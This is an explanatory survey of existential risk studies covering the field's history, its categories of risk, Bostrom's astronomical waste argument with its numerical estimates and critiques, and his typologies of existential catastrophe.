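# Existential Risk Studies: Its Scope, the Main Categories of Risk and the Astronomical Waste Argument

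## What existential risk means and how its study became a field

Existential risk studies is the academic study of events that could end humanity, or leave people alive but permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Researchers call the danger of such an event an existential risk and the event itself an existential catastrophe. The field covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). It is only about two decades old, and researchers still disagree about fairly basic questions, including what "existential risk" covers and why the subject matters.

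In extinction, the simplest case, every human dies, or too few survive to sustain themselves or reproduce. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that made the Chicxulub crater in Mexico 66 million years ago, might cause extinction, although ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that some scholars expect a few populations to survive.

A catastrophe can also be existential if it leaves survivors. Suppose a war and the famine after it kill most people and wreck industry, and the survivors' descendants farm for as long as the species lasts but never rebuild science, cities or long-distance trade. Humanity is not extinct, but it has lost nearly all its long-term potential, meaning the range of good futures that were still open to it. If the descendants instead recover after a thousand years, the same war was a global catastrophe but not an existential one.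 People living through the first century of the catastrophe could not tell which kind it was.

Global catastrophic risk, the wider category, is a risk of very great harm worldwide from which humanity might recover. The Black Death is the usual historical example. The threshold for harm is a matter of convention, and *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) describes several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković suggested ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses. The Global Challenges Foundation, which funds and publishes work on these risks, later proposed the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. The climate researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. The influenza of 1918 killed 100 million people on the highest estimate, about 5.4% of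 humanity, which is well above the ten-million threshold but below the 10% one.

Expected value is one of three ideas from ethics and decision theory that come up often in this literature. An action's expected value is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Saving 100 people for certain has an expected value of 100 lives, while a 1% chance of saving 20,000 has an expected value of 200, so someone who goes by expected value alone would take the gamble.

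Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when they live. Additional happy people increase that total, so extinction would prevent the well-being of everyone who would have lived later. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described extinction as "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian standpoint.

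People who take a person-affecting view think that what matters is how outcomes affect those who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create someone harms no one. The philosopher Jan Narveson wanted utilitarians to improve the lives of whoever exists and to stay "neutral about making happy people". Supporters and critics of this view can agree that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but they disagree about whether the absence of later generations would also be bad.

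### From the atomic scientists to the institutes

Before the nineteenth century, hardly anyone thought humanity could end through natural causes. Beard and Torres (2024) give several reasons in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. Most naturalists doubted that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons, and most people set humans apart from other animals until Darwin. Even then, the only mechanism scientists agreed could kill everyone was the universe very slowly running out of usable energy.

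Scientists in Chicago who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and published its first issue four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), the founders thought that public pressure made politicians act responsibly and that education was the way to create it. In 1947 they put the Doomsday Clock on the cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. The *Bulletin* has reset it since then, including to two minutes in 1953 after the first hydrogen bomb tests, 17 minutes in 1991 and 90 seconds in 2023. The settings are judgements, made at first by an editor and later by a board, rather than measurements.

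In a 1955 manifesto, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and several colleagues warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led two years later to the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists on both sides of the Cold War talking.

In the 1980s the worry about nuclear war shifted from radioactive fallout to the climate. Luis and Walter Alvarez had proposed in 1980 that dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sunlight and killed the dinosaurs. Carl Sagan and four other scientists then modelled how soot from burning cities could block sunlight in a similar way, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. Beard and Bronson concede that the modelling looked primitive even at the time, and scientists still argue over how much cooling a limited war would cause. But the modelling gave researchers a physical explanation of how a war between a few countries could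 cause hunger worldwide.

The philosopher John Leslie then examined the whole range of threats in *The End of the World* (1996). The cosmologist Martin Rees did the same in *Our Final Century* (2003), covering biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments as well as the older dangers.

Beard and Torres nonetheless date the start of the field proper to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Earlier authors had mostly studied one hazard at a time and asked how many people it would kill. Bostrom asked how any hazard would affect humanity's prospects, and defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classified these risks by how that potential is lost, so his list included permanent stagnation as well as extinction.

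Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was founded in 2011 or 2012, depending on the source. The risk scholar Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, and the Future of Life Institute followed in 2014. Insiders have written much of the field's history. Sundaram and Mani work at the Cambridge centre, and Beard and Torres write as researchers in the field, though often critical ones.

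### Three waves

Beard and Torres sort work on existential risk between 2002 and 2020 into three waves, each with its own way of defining and studying the risk. The waves overlap, and many researchers have worked in more than one.

The first wave formed around Bostrom and other transhumanists, people who want to use technology to carry humans past their biological limits. Many of them were also drawn to total utilitarianism. For them, an existential risk was anything that could keep humanity from a stable, technologically mature and possibly enormous future. They took their main method from the atomic-era scientists, who traced the steps from a single hazard's cause to catastrophe and looked for a step to block. For nuclear war, the chain runs from the exchange of weapons to burning cities, soot in the stratosphere and failed harvests. Beard and Torres call this the etiological approach and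 point out that it works only when there are few causal routes and each is simple enough to model.

Some first-wave authors also tried to infer humanity's future from its position in time. In his doomsday argument, Leslie asks readers to treat themselves as random draws from all the humans who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion people have lived so far. A random draw could easily fall this early if the final total is 200 billion, but would be very unlikely to if it is 100 trillion, so Leslie concluded that people underestimate the chance that humanity will end early. This reasoning has found much more acceptance inside the field than outside it.

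Effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do the most good they can with their money and time, brought the second wave after 2009. Many effective altruists began by working on global poverty and later turned to the far future, reasoning that most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Nick Beckstead developed this position, now called longtermism, in his doctoral thesis.

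In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, two other members of the movement, proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They had in mind cases such as a worldwide totalitarian state that eventually falls. Bostrom's definition has trouble counting the rise of such a state as an existential catastrophe, since humanity later recovers its potential, but it could still destroy much of the future's expected value when it happens.

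Researchers in this wave assigned subjective probabilities to risks, polled experts and built simple models. They also ranked problems by importance, tractability and how few people were already working on them. The last criterion helps explain their attention to AI, where they thought extra money would do more good than in nuclear security or climate policy. The movement used its money to support the Oxford institute and help found several of the others.

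The third wave grew out of contact with disaster research, environmental science and public policy. Its members share no ethical theory, and some reject the aim of maximising future value. They use looser definitions, often just naming the outcome they mean, such as extinction or the collapse of civilisation, or using the broader idea of global catastrophic risk. They mainly share a distrust of explanations that trace a catastrophe through a single causal chain. Disaster researchers have long held that a hazard does its damage where people are exposed and vulnerable to it. Third-wave authors apply this idea to civilisation as a whole, arguing that a modest shock might bring down a fragile system.

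In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge proposed a practical way to analyse a catastrophe by identifying three elements: a critical system that fails, a means by which the harm spreads worldwide, and a failure to prevent or contain it. If a large asteroid hit, the critical system would be the food supply, the dust cloud would spread the harm, and the failure would be that nobody could stop the asteroid. Soot from burning cities or particles from a supervolcano would harm the food supply in much the same way, so a more resilient food supply would help against all three. Someone studying only asteroids could easily miss this.

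The boundaries between the waves are rough. Sundaram and Mani, summarising the scheme, place Bostrom's work in the second wave, apparently because they count the atomic-era scientists as the first. The scheme is still a reasonably good guide to the disagreements, since people who define the subject by lost potential tend to look for different dangers than people who define it by collapse.

### How large the field is

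Estimates of the size of the literature depend heavily on the search method. Sundaram and Mani searched two large databases of academic literature for English-language publications up to 2024. They found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" in Scopus, and 244 and 76 in Web of Science. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched the open catalogue OpenAlex for either phrase, including in full texts where available, and found 3,437 documents. Full-text searches also pick up passing mentions and papers about the "existential risk" to an industry or a single patient. After filtering, the team based its review on 1,105 documents. The growth of the literature is clearer than its total size, with annual output rising from around ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

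Jehn and colleagues grouped the documents into ten clusters by how much their reference lists overlap. Four clusters are about particular dangers or technologies: AI, pandemics, climate change and new biotechnology. One contains the field's founding texts, and another is about transhumanism. The remaining four cover how to govern the risks, how to manage and reduce them, how people reason about them, and how to feed the world after a disaster.

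AI accounts for about a quarter of publications on existential risk in a typical year, and climate change for slightly less. Nuclear war, the danger that started the field, does not form a separate cluster of publications.

Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications in this dataset. In Sundaram and Mani's dataset the figure is 64.8%, compared with 3.4% for South America and 1.1% for Africa, though a search confined to English will exaggerate the imbalance. They also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their own appendix lists a graduate school at Kyoto University and a centre at Peking University. About three quarters of the authors in the OpenAlex data are men, judging by first names, as are all ten of the most prolific.

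Any count of this kind misses a lot of work. Researchers on AI safety often publish on web forums, and Sundaram and Mani mention work that circulates only as shared Google documents. Other researchers study the same dangers without using the field's vocabulary. Specialists on nuclear war had their own literature decades before Bostrom coined his term and have had little reason to adopt it, which probably explains the missing cluster. Jehn's own study of seaweed as a food source after a nuclear war contains neither phrase, so his search did not pick it up. The counts are good evidence that the field has grown, but much weaker evidence of how much attention each danger gets.

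### The main categories of risk

ÓhÉigeartaigh divides the possible causes of extinction into exogenous risks, which arise broadly outside human activity, and endogenous risks, which people cause or are closely involved in. His exogenous risks include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, the vast lava flows called flood basalts, and the slow brightening of the sun. They also include exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts, which could strip away much of the ozone layer.

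The endogenous list is longer and covers climate change and ecological damage, biological agents, nuclear war, AI, physics experiments that might go catastrophically wrong, and technologies not yet invented. ÓhÉigeartaigh also counts natural pandemics as endogenous, on the grounds that the way people live with animals and with one another largely determines how far a disease spreads.

Human society also affects how much harm some of the exogenous risks would do. The number of deaths after a supervolcanic eruption would depend on food stocks, trade and whether governments cooperate, even though no human action causes the eruption. Early humans survived large eruptions without depending on global supply chains, so their survival is only partial evidence about how a modern civilisation would fare.

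There is also a much better record of exogenous hazards than of endogenous ones. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often exogenous hazards occur, while some of the technologies behind endogenous hazards have no record. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges extinction from exogenous hazards extremely unlikely. He thinks most endogenous hazards would probably not kill everyone on their own either, but that future technologies are plausibly the greatest direct threat.

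## The astronomical waste argument: where it came from and how it works

Much of the case for singling out existential risk goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a seven-page paper about settling space. Bostrom tried to estimate what humanity loses by spreading to other stars late, and what it would lose by never doing so. Most of the ideas in the paper already existed. Other writers had counted the people extinction would prevent from existing, and Milan Ćirković had estimated the loss from delay a year earlier.

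### Counting people who might never live

In 1983, during the debate over nuclear winter, Carl Sagan estimated how many future people would never be born if humanity went extinct. Until shortly before then, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit for a nuclear war, and some people argued that killing everyone would be only about ten times worse. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) replied that they were leaving out everyone who would have been born later. He assumed a steady population, lives of about 100 years and a future of ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 successive lifetimes, so his total of some 500 trillion people still to come implies about five billion alive at a time. That total is about a million times the toll of a war that kills hundreds of millions.

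Sagan offered the number for people who wanted one. He thought extinction would also destroy culture and science, and undo what earlier generations had done for their descendants.

A year later the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed that the difference between the second and third was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second, though he thought most people see it the other way round. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far. At the population of the time, the 100% war would kill roughly fifty million more people than the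 99% war, and it would also prevent the rest of that history. The difference is that large only if the survivors of the 99% war would eventually recover.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret the lost future achievements. He thought the greatest progress might come in secular ethics, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

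Parfit found the total view very hard to accept because it implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. So a person can think extinction is uniquely bad without being a total utilitarian. But later versions of the argument multiply value by the number of lives, and someone who cares mainly about the highest achievements has no obvious reason to think a thousand inhabited galaxies are a thousand times better than one.

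The physicist Adrian Kent made a similar calculation in 2000, when he asked what chance of a physics experiment destroying the Earth would be low enough to accept. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he assumed a population of ten billion, with one-hundredth of it replaced each year for a billion years. This gives 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times the number of people who would die in the disaster. Anyone who counts those lives should demand a correspondingly smaller chance of disaster. Kent admitted that this was controversial, and asked who would be worse off if those future lives were lost.

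For most of Western history such sums would have made little sense. In Hear This Idea's interview and summary, *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the historian of ideas argues that people used to think value was indestructible and that its total stayed the same whatever humans did. Many also thought that other worlds were full of life. Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. In such a universe, the end of humanity would be a local misfortune. By 1973 the astronomer Ernst Öpik could write that people might carelessly trade away "thousands of future generations which never will behold the light of day."

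### Ćirković puts a price on delay

Sagan, Parfit and Kent asked how much would be lost if humanity went extinct, assuming it stayed on Earth. Ćirković considered the galaxies around ours and asked how much would be lost by delaying their colonisation.

*Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (Ćirković, 2002) begins with an imaginary civilisation whose astronomers believe they can live for ever by drawing energy from a growing volume of space. They see no need to hurry. Then they discover that the expansion of their universe will speed up. Distant regions will become permanently unreachable, and space will never cool below a certain temperature, so thinking will always require some minimum amount of energy. Their future is therefore finite, and how much they can do with it depends on how early they start. Ćirković thought that astronomers on Earth had recently discovered much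 the same thing.

Ćirković measured a civilisation's success by the total number of "observer-moments", or moments of experience, had by everyone who ever lives in it. To estimate the loss from a delay, he looked at the Local Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and that Bostrom calls the Virgo Supercluster. Its stars shine with the power of about 10¹² Suns, and nearly all of that light escapes into empty space. Physics limits how much information a computer can process with a given amount of energy at a given temperature. At roughly today's temperature of deep space, a century of that starlight could power the processing of about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits. Ćirković supposed that a civilisation could use a tenth of this, and he took from the physicist Freeman Dyson the estimate that a human being amounts to about 10²³ bits. Dividing the usable bits by Dyson's figure gives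 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes lost for every century that humanity delays settling the supercluster.

Ćirković concluded that humanity should expand into space without delay, since an overly cautious approach might deprive it of a substantial fraction of all the experience it could have had. He left existential risk out of his calculation, but mentioned it as a further reason for haste, because a civilisation that has not yet spread is easier to destroy.

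In *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, the journal editor Mark Walker (2002) announced Ćirković's paper and an early version of Bostrom's as the first two papers of an online symposium that June. Bostrom cites Ćirković's estimate, rounded to 10⁴⁶, but does not build on it because he wanted a lower bound that the true loss would almost certainly exceed. He also objected that Ćirković had treated all the lost energy as usable, when no known technology comes anywhere near using it. Ćirković had in fact assumed that a tenth was usable, but the objection hardly depends on the difference.

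### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom instead based his estimate only on machines that engineers had at least described in outline. He put the number of stars in the supercluster at about 10¹³, or ten trillion. The futurist Robert Bradbury had estimated that a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by a single star, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A typical estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and Bostrom thought simulating a convincing environment would not add much to this. Each star could therefore power 10²⁵ simulated human minds at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸.

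If each of those lives lasts a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century contains about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

He then repeated the calculation for readers who doubt that software can be a person. This time he assumed that ten billion biological humans could live around an average star.

| | Software minds | Biological humans |
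|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10¹³ |

Even the biological figure comes to about thirty trillion lives per second, which is several thousand times the present population of the Earth.

The software column is more speculative. Bradbury's figure comes from a manuscript about a machine that nobody has built. Estimates of the brain's processing power depend on how much of the activity in and between neurons matters to thought, which neuroscientists have not settled. The largest uncertainty is whether a computer running the right program would have any experiences, because if it would not, the correct number of lives in this column is zero.

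The biological column avoids that problem, but Bostrom gives no source for ten billion people per star. Few stars are likely to have a planet as habitable as Earth, so most of these people would probably need artificial habitats. Bostrom (2012) was more cautious in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where he assumed one habitable planet for every thousand stars, with a billion people on each, or an average of a million people per star. Using that average in the 2003 calculation cuts the loss ten-thousandfold, to about three billion lives per second.

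That is still an enormous number, which is all Bostrom wanted from this part of the paper. The exact inputs matter even less for his next step, because his comparison between delay and extinction does not use the count.

### From speed to safety

If bringing settlement forward by one second adds at least 10¹³ lives, then at this stage of the argument, someone who speeds up technology or economic growth even slightly would seem to do more good than almost any charity. Ćirković's argument more or less ended with this conclusion.

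Bostrom pointed out that humanity might also fail to settle space at all. A delay loses only the years before settlement begins, while extinction or a permanent collapse loses all the years that would have followed as well. Galaxies last for billions of years, and what people do now is unlikely to shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve whose height shows how well things are going at each moment. A delay removes a thin strip of that area, while an existential catastrophe removes everything after the date it happens. Because such a catastrophe could happen soon and people could act to prevent it, work on a danger in the next few decades can affect the value of the entire future.

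Suppose a settled future would last *T* years and produce value *V* each year.

- A delay of *d* years costs *V* × *d*.
- Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one percentage point gains 0.01 × *V* × *T* in expected value.
- The two are equal when *d* = 0.01 × *T*.

*V* has dropped out, so the result doesn't depend on the estimates for stars, computers or brains, only on the length of the future. If that is a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years. Bostrom gives the result without showing the calculation, and says "over 10 million years", presumably because galaxies last for several billion.

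*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, lists several possible lengths for humanity's future. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has a little over 200,000 years left, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth about 2,000 years of delay. If it lasts until the last ordinary stars have formed, trillions of years from now, the same reduction is worth tens of billions of years. Even in the shortest of these futures, reducing risk by a full percentage point is worth more than avoiding a delay of a few decades.

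EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, also gives an estimate from the researcher Paul Christiano, based on how fast the universe's usable resources decay. The universe is around ten billion years old, so these resources are unlikely to decay much faster than one part in ten billion per year, which seems to fit astronomers' observations. A decade of delay would then waste about a billionth of what humanity could achieve. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade would lose a thousandth of it in expectation, a million times more. On these figures, one percentage point of risk is equivalent to 100 million years of delay. The estimate is rough, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a thousand, reducing risk would still matter far more than avoiding delay.

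Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a standard utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". Elsewhere he proposed a more modest rule of thumb, which he named maxipok, to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. In the 2003 paper he also wrote that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement would outweigh any effect on its date, which is too strong if taken literally. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay cancels out a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, and many individual actions might change the risk by less than that.

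The ten million years is an exchange rate, not a proposal, and it helps people choose only when speed and safety conflict. They may not always conflict, since a new technology could protect people against disease or asteroids, and Ćirković reasonably pointed out that a species on one planet is easier to wipe out. The EA Forum entry attributes most existential risk to new technologies themselves and concludes, more carefully, that people should judge faster development mainly by its effect on risk. The exchange rate also depends on humanity having a long future after it avoids a catastrophe. If another catastrophe is likely to follow within a few centuries, *T* is short and a point of risk reduction justifies a much shorter delay.

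The case for speed has a further problem, which Bostrom's paper does not discuss. Starting a year earlier adds a year only if the end date stays the same, as it would if humanity lasted until the stars burned out. But if humanity will destroy itself a fixed time after inventing some dangerous technology, bringing all progress forward by a year also brings the end forward by a year, and no time is gained. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, argues that so little is known about whether progress would bring the end forward that the standard case for general progress is in doubt. He suggests either learning more about how progress affects extinction or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. This problem weakens the case for speed but does not affect the case for safety.

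### What the argument needs

Bostrom was fairly open about his assumptions and thought that most of them could bend. Some bend further than others.

Bostrom assumes that the extra lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that present lives are usually worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not do so. If the average life were worse than no life at all, a larger future would be worse in direct proportion to its size, and delaying settlement would be a benefit. The probability of settling space is therefore a poor proxy for safety unless the settlers also live well. Bostrom's definition of existential risk partly covers this, because a permanently wretched future would also count as a drastic loss of potential.

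Bostrom also has to assume that value adds up across lives. On the simplest version, two equally happy people contribute twice as much as one, however many others already exist. Pleasure need not be the only thing that makes these lives valuable, and he mentions that relationships, character and the appreciation of beauty might also do so. Someone who values diversity might think that the hundredth billion cultures add less than the first, but the conclusion still holds for that person if some significant part of what they value keeps growing with the population.

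The implications are less clear for someone who cares about the average quality of life rather than the total. Once future people vastly outnumber everyone else, their average almost determines the overall average, and making them ten times more numerous changes very little. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas work out how large an improvement in its own lives the present generation should be willing to give up to avoid existential catastrophe. For someone who cares about the average, the answer depends on how many people are alive now and how much better future lives would be than theirs, and barely depends on the number of future people.

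But an average over all lives also includes those nobody can now affect, such as people and animals who have already died and any beings in distant galaxies. Suppose this background population is much bigger than humanity's whole future. Each additional future person then shifts the average by a tiny, almost constant amount, so the size of the future matters again. Future people would raise the average only if they were better off than the background average. If most of the background population is wild animals with short, hard lives, future people would easily exceed that average. If it is flourishing aliens, they might not, and human extinction could raise the average.

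Discounting, which means giving later lives less weight than present ones, weakens the argument more than Bostrom allows. He says the argument still works with "some degree" of it, and notes that infinitely large futures might force even utilitarians to give up perfect impartiality about time. But if the weight of a life falls by 1% a year, 10³⁸ lives about 8,800 years from now count for less than one life today. Light from the centre of the Virgo Supercluster takes around fifty million years to reach the Earth, so at that rate settling the supercluster is worth essentially nothing. Discounting also changes the trade between speed and safety. Without it, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years. At 1% a year it is worth a delay of about one year, and at 0.1% about ten. The argument holds only if the discount rate is tiny or falls towards zero over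 time.

Most utilitarians reject this kind of discounting because it seems arbitrary to care less about someone's pain based on when it occurs. Beard and Kaczmarek disagree in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, arguing that moral concern for well-being should decrease over time. They appeal to equality, special duties and the fact that future people's existence is contingent. If they are right, the strength of the astronomical waste argument depends on how quickly concern should fall.

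Space settlement may not be possible. No human has yet visited even another planet. If humanity can never leave the solar system, the huge loss from delay disappears, but much of the case for safety remains. There would still be Kent's 10¹⁷ lives on Earth, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of ten million years, because that figure depends on how long the future lasts, not on how many people live in it. Ćirković allows for partial failure by multiplying his estimate by the fraction of bright matter that people can reach.

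Someone who merely doubts that settlement is feasible might make the same argument with probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10³⁸ lives per century still gives an expected 10³⁵ lives per century. The same calculation can be repeated with far smaller chances, which should make people a bit nervous. Bostrom lists extremely small chances, along with infinite values, among the unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning.

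The calculation also assumes that the supercluster is empty. Ćirković explicitly assumes that humanity is its first technological civilisation. Bostrom limits his estimate to one supercluster, a small part of what humanity might reach, partly because a larger region is more likely to include places that others have settled first. If other civilisations exist and their lives matter as much as human ones, much of what humans fail to use would not go to waste, and human extinction would be a smaller loss overall than the calculation suggests. But for anyone who cares specifically about humanity and its descendants, rivals would reduce what there is to gain and also make delay more harmful, since a late arrival might find the best places taken.

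The argument so far assumes that failing to create happy people is a loss, which people with a person-affecting view deny. Bostrom offers them a separate argument based on the chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy a settled universe.

### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

In Bostrom's 2003 paper, "astronomical waste" means the loss from delaying space settlement, since starlight that could have supported lives goes unused every year. His main point was that this loss matters much less than the risk of never settling space. Later writers have mostly used the phrase to mean the loss if space is never settled.

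The EA Forum entry includes examples from the researcher Carl Shulman, who wrote in 2012 of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid suddenly made humanity extinct, and Siebe Rozendal, who wrote in 2019 that extinction itself would be an astronomical waste. Academic authors use "the astronomical waste argument" in a similar way. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković, considers whether advanced civilisations might lie dormant until the universe is much colder, when each unit of energy would allow far more computation. They write that such a future would strengthen the astronomical waste argument, because the higher stakes make it more important to reduce risk early. Calling this dormancy waste would be slightly odd in Bostrom's original sense, since the civilisations would be delaying on purpose.

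The older sense of the term, the loss from delay, is still in use. Another EA Forum entry, on speeding up development, mentions astronomical waste as a possible reason for going faster. The Alignment Forum's *Astronomical Waste*, a short definition on a site for AI safety researchers, mixes the loss from delay with the loss from failure. It begins with the opportunities humanity loses by not colonising the universe, which could mean colonising it late or never, and then describes the energy lost in any given year. The first EA Forum entry suggests keeping "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay and using "astronomical stakes", the title of a 2015 talk by Bostrom, for the loss from failure.

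Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ is the number of lives lost per century of delay in settling the supercluster, though it is easily mistaken for the total lost if humanity goes extinct. A billion years contain ten million centuries, so on the same assumptions, never settling the supercluster would mean losing about 10⁴⁵ lives.

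## The view that humanity's long-term potential comes first

Bostrom's 2003 calculation gave him a reason to put safety ahead of speed, but it didn't settle what counts as safety. If nearly everything worth having lies in the future, then an event that ruins the future is about as bad as extinction, even if it kills nobody. In two other papers, one from 2002 and one from about 2013, he worked out which events would ruin it.

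### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each person would be harmed. A terminal risk either kills its victims or harms them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they hoped for. For a single person, a life sentence in prison would be an example.

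| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Endurable" is a technical term. A ten-year Nazi-style empire would count as endurable for humanity, because humanity could recover, but terminal for many of its victims.

Bostrom treated probability as a third dimension of risk, meaning the best estimate anyone can make with the knowledge available at the time. The first atomic bomb test therefore counts as an existential risk, because some people feared the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know it couldn't have.

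He then divided existential risks into four types:

- Bangs are fairly sudden disasters that make intelligent life from Earth extinct. A terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads widely before anyone falls ill.
- In a crunch, people survive but never become "posthuman", which roughly means using technology to go far beyond present human limits. Civilisation might collapse after using up the easily mined coal, oil and metals, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild.
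- In a shriek, humanity does become posthuman, but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. The first person to upload their mind to a computer might make themselves vastly more intelligent, take power and arrange the world to suit their own tastes.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what made it valuable. Beings who spend some of their resources on play might lose out, over a long period, to rivals who never do.

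Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and gave shrieks a substantial probability.

The scheme had some awkward features. Three of the four types refer to posthumanity, so readers who did not share the transhumanists' hopes had little reason to adopt it. A slow extinction was neither a bang nor a crunch. Bostrom also noticed a problem that he left unsolved. If a desirable future has to include the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity that took eighty years would be a shriek, since almost all of them would be dead by then.

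### Technological maturity

In the 2013 journal article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom replaced posthumanity with technological maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. It could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build conscious machines. It need not do these things, as long as it could do them easily and quickly. Maturity matters to Bostrom because it would let a civilisation reach far more matter and energy, and waste less of both in producing whatever it values.

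He also extended the grid through time. An existential risk now had to threaten all, or almost all, future generations with death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. The four types became four classes:

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world government blocks new technology for good |
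| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but wastes most of the possible value, and nobody can put this right | Machines without consciousness replace people, leaving a rich world with nobody to enjoy it |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Hostile aliens conquer humanity's descendants |

"Humanity" here means intelligent life that originates on Earth, so people evolving or redesigning themselves into another species would not in itself be a catastrophe. Dying out when the universe runs out of usable energy would not be a catastrophe either, if humanity had already realised a good part of its potential. Bostrom calls that outcome an existential success.

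Permanent stagnation is hard to bring about. Civilisation might repeatedly collapse and recover, but the cause would have to be strong enough to bring it down every time without ever killing everyone. Bostrom thinks that over long periods humanity would probably break out of such a cycle, either by reaching maturity or by going extinct.

People today can do little about subsequent ruination except help humanity reach maturity in good shape. Its probability still affects the value of preventing extinction now, and Bostrom gives several reasons to think it unlikely. No disaster on a single planet could kill a species with many self-sufficient colonies, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and a mature civilisation would have superintelligent advice. These are reasonable guesses about a society nobody has seen, and the value he places on reducing risk depends on them.

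### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth

The 2003 paper estimated the number of lives lost per century of delay. In 2013, Bostrom estimated in three ways how many lives in total an existential catastrophe might prevent.

| Who lives in the future | Assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Humans across the reachable universe | One habitable planet per thousand stars, each with a billion people for a billion years | 10³⁴ life-years |
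| Emulated minds, meaning brains simulated on computers | The 2003 estimate of 10²⁵ minds per star, for five billion years | 10⁵⁴ life-years |

The reachable universe here is a sphere about 15 billion light years in radius, and the second total implies that it contains roughly 10¹⁹ stars. The two larger totals are in life-years rather than lives. At a hundred years per life, they come to 10³² and 10⁵² lives.

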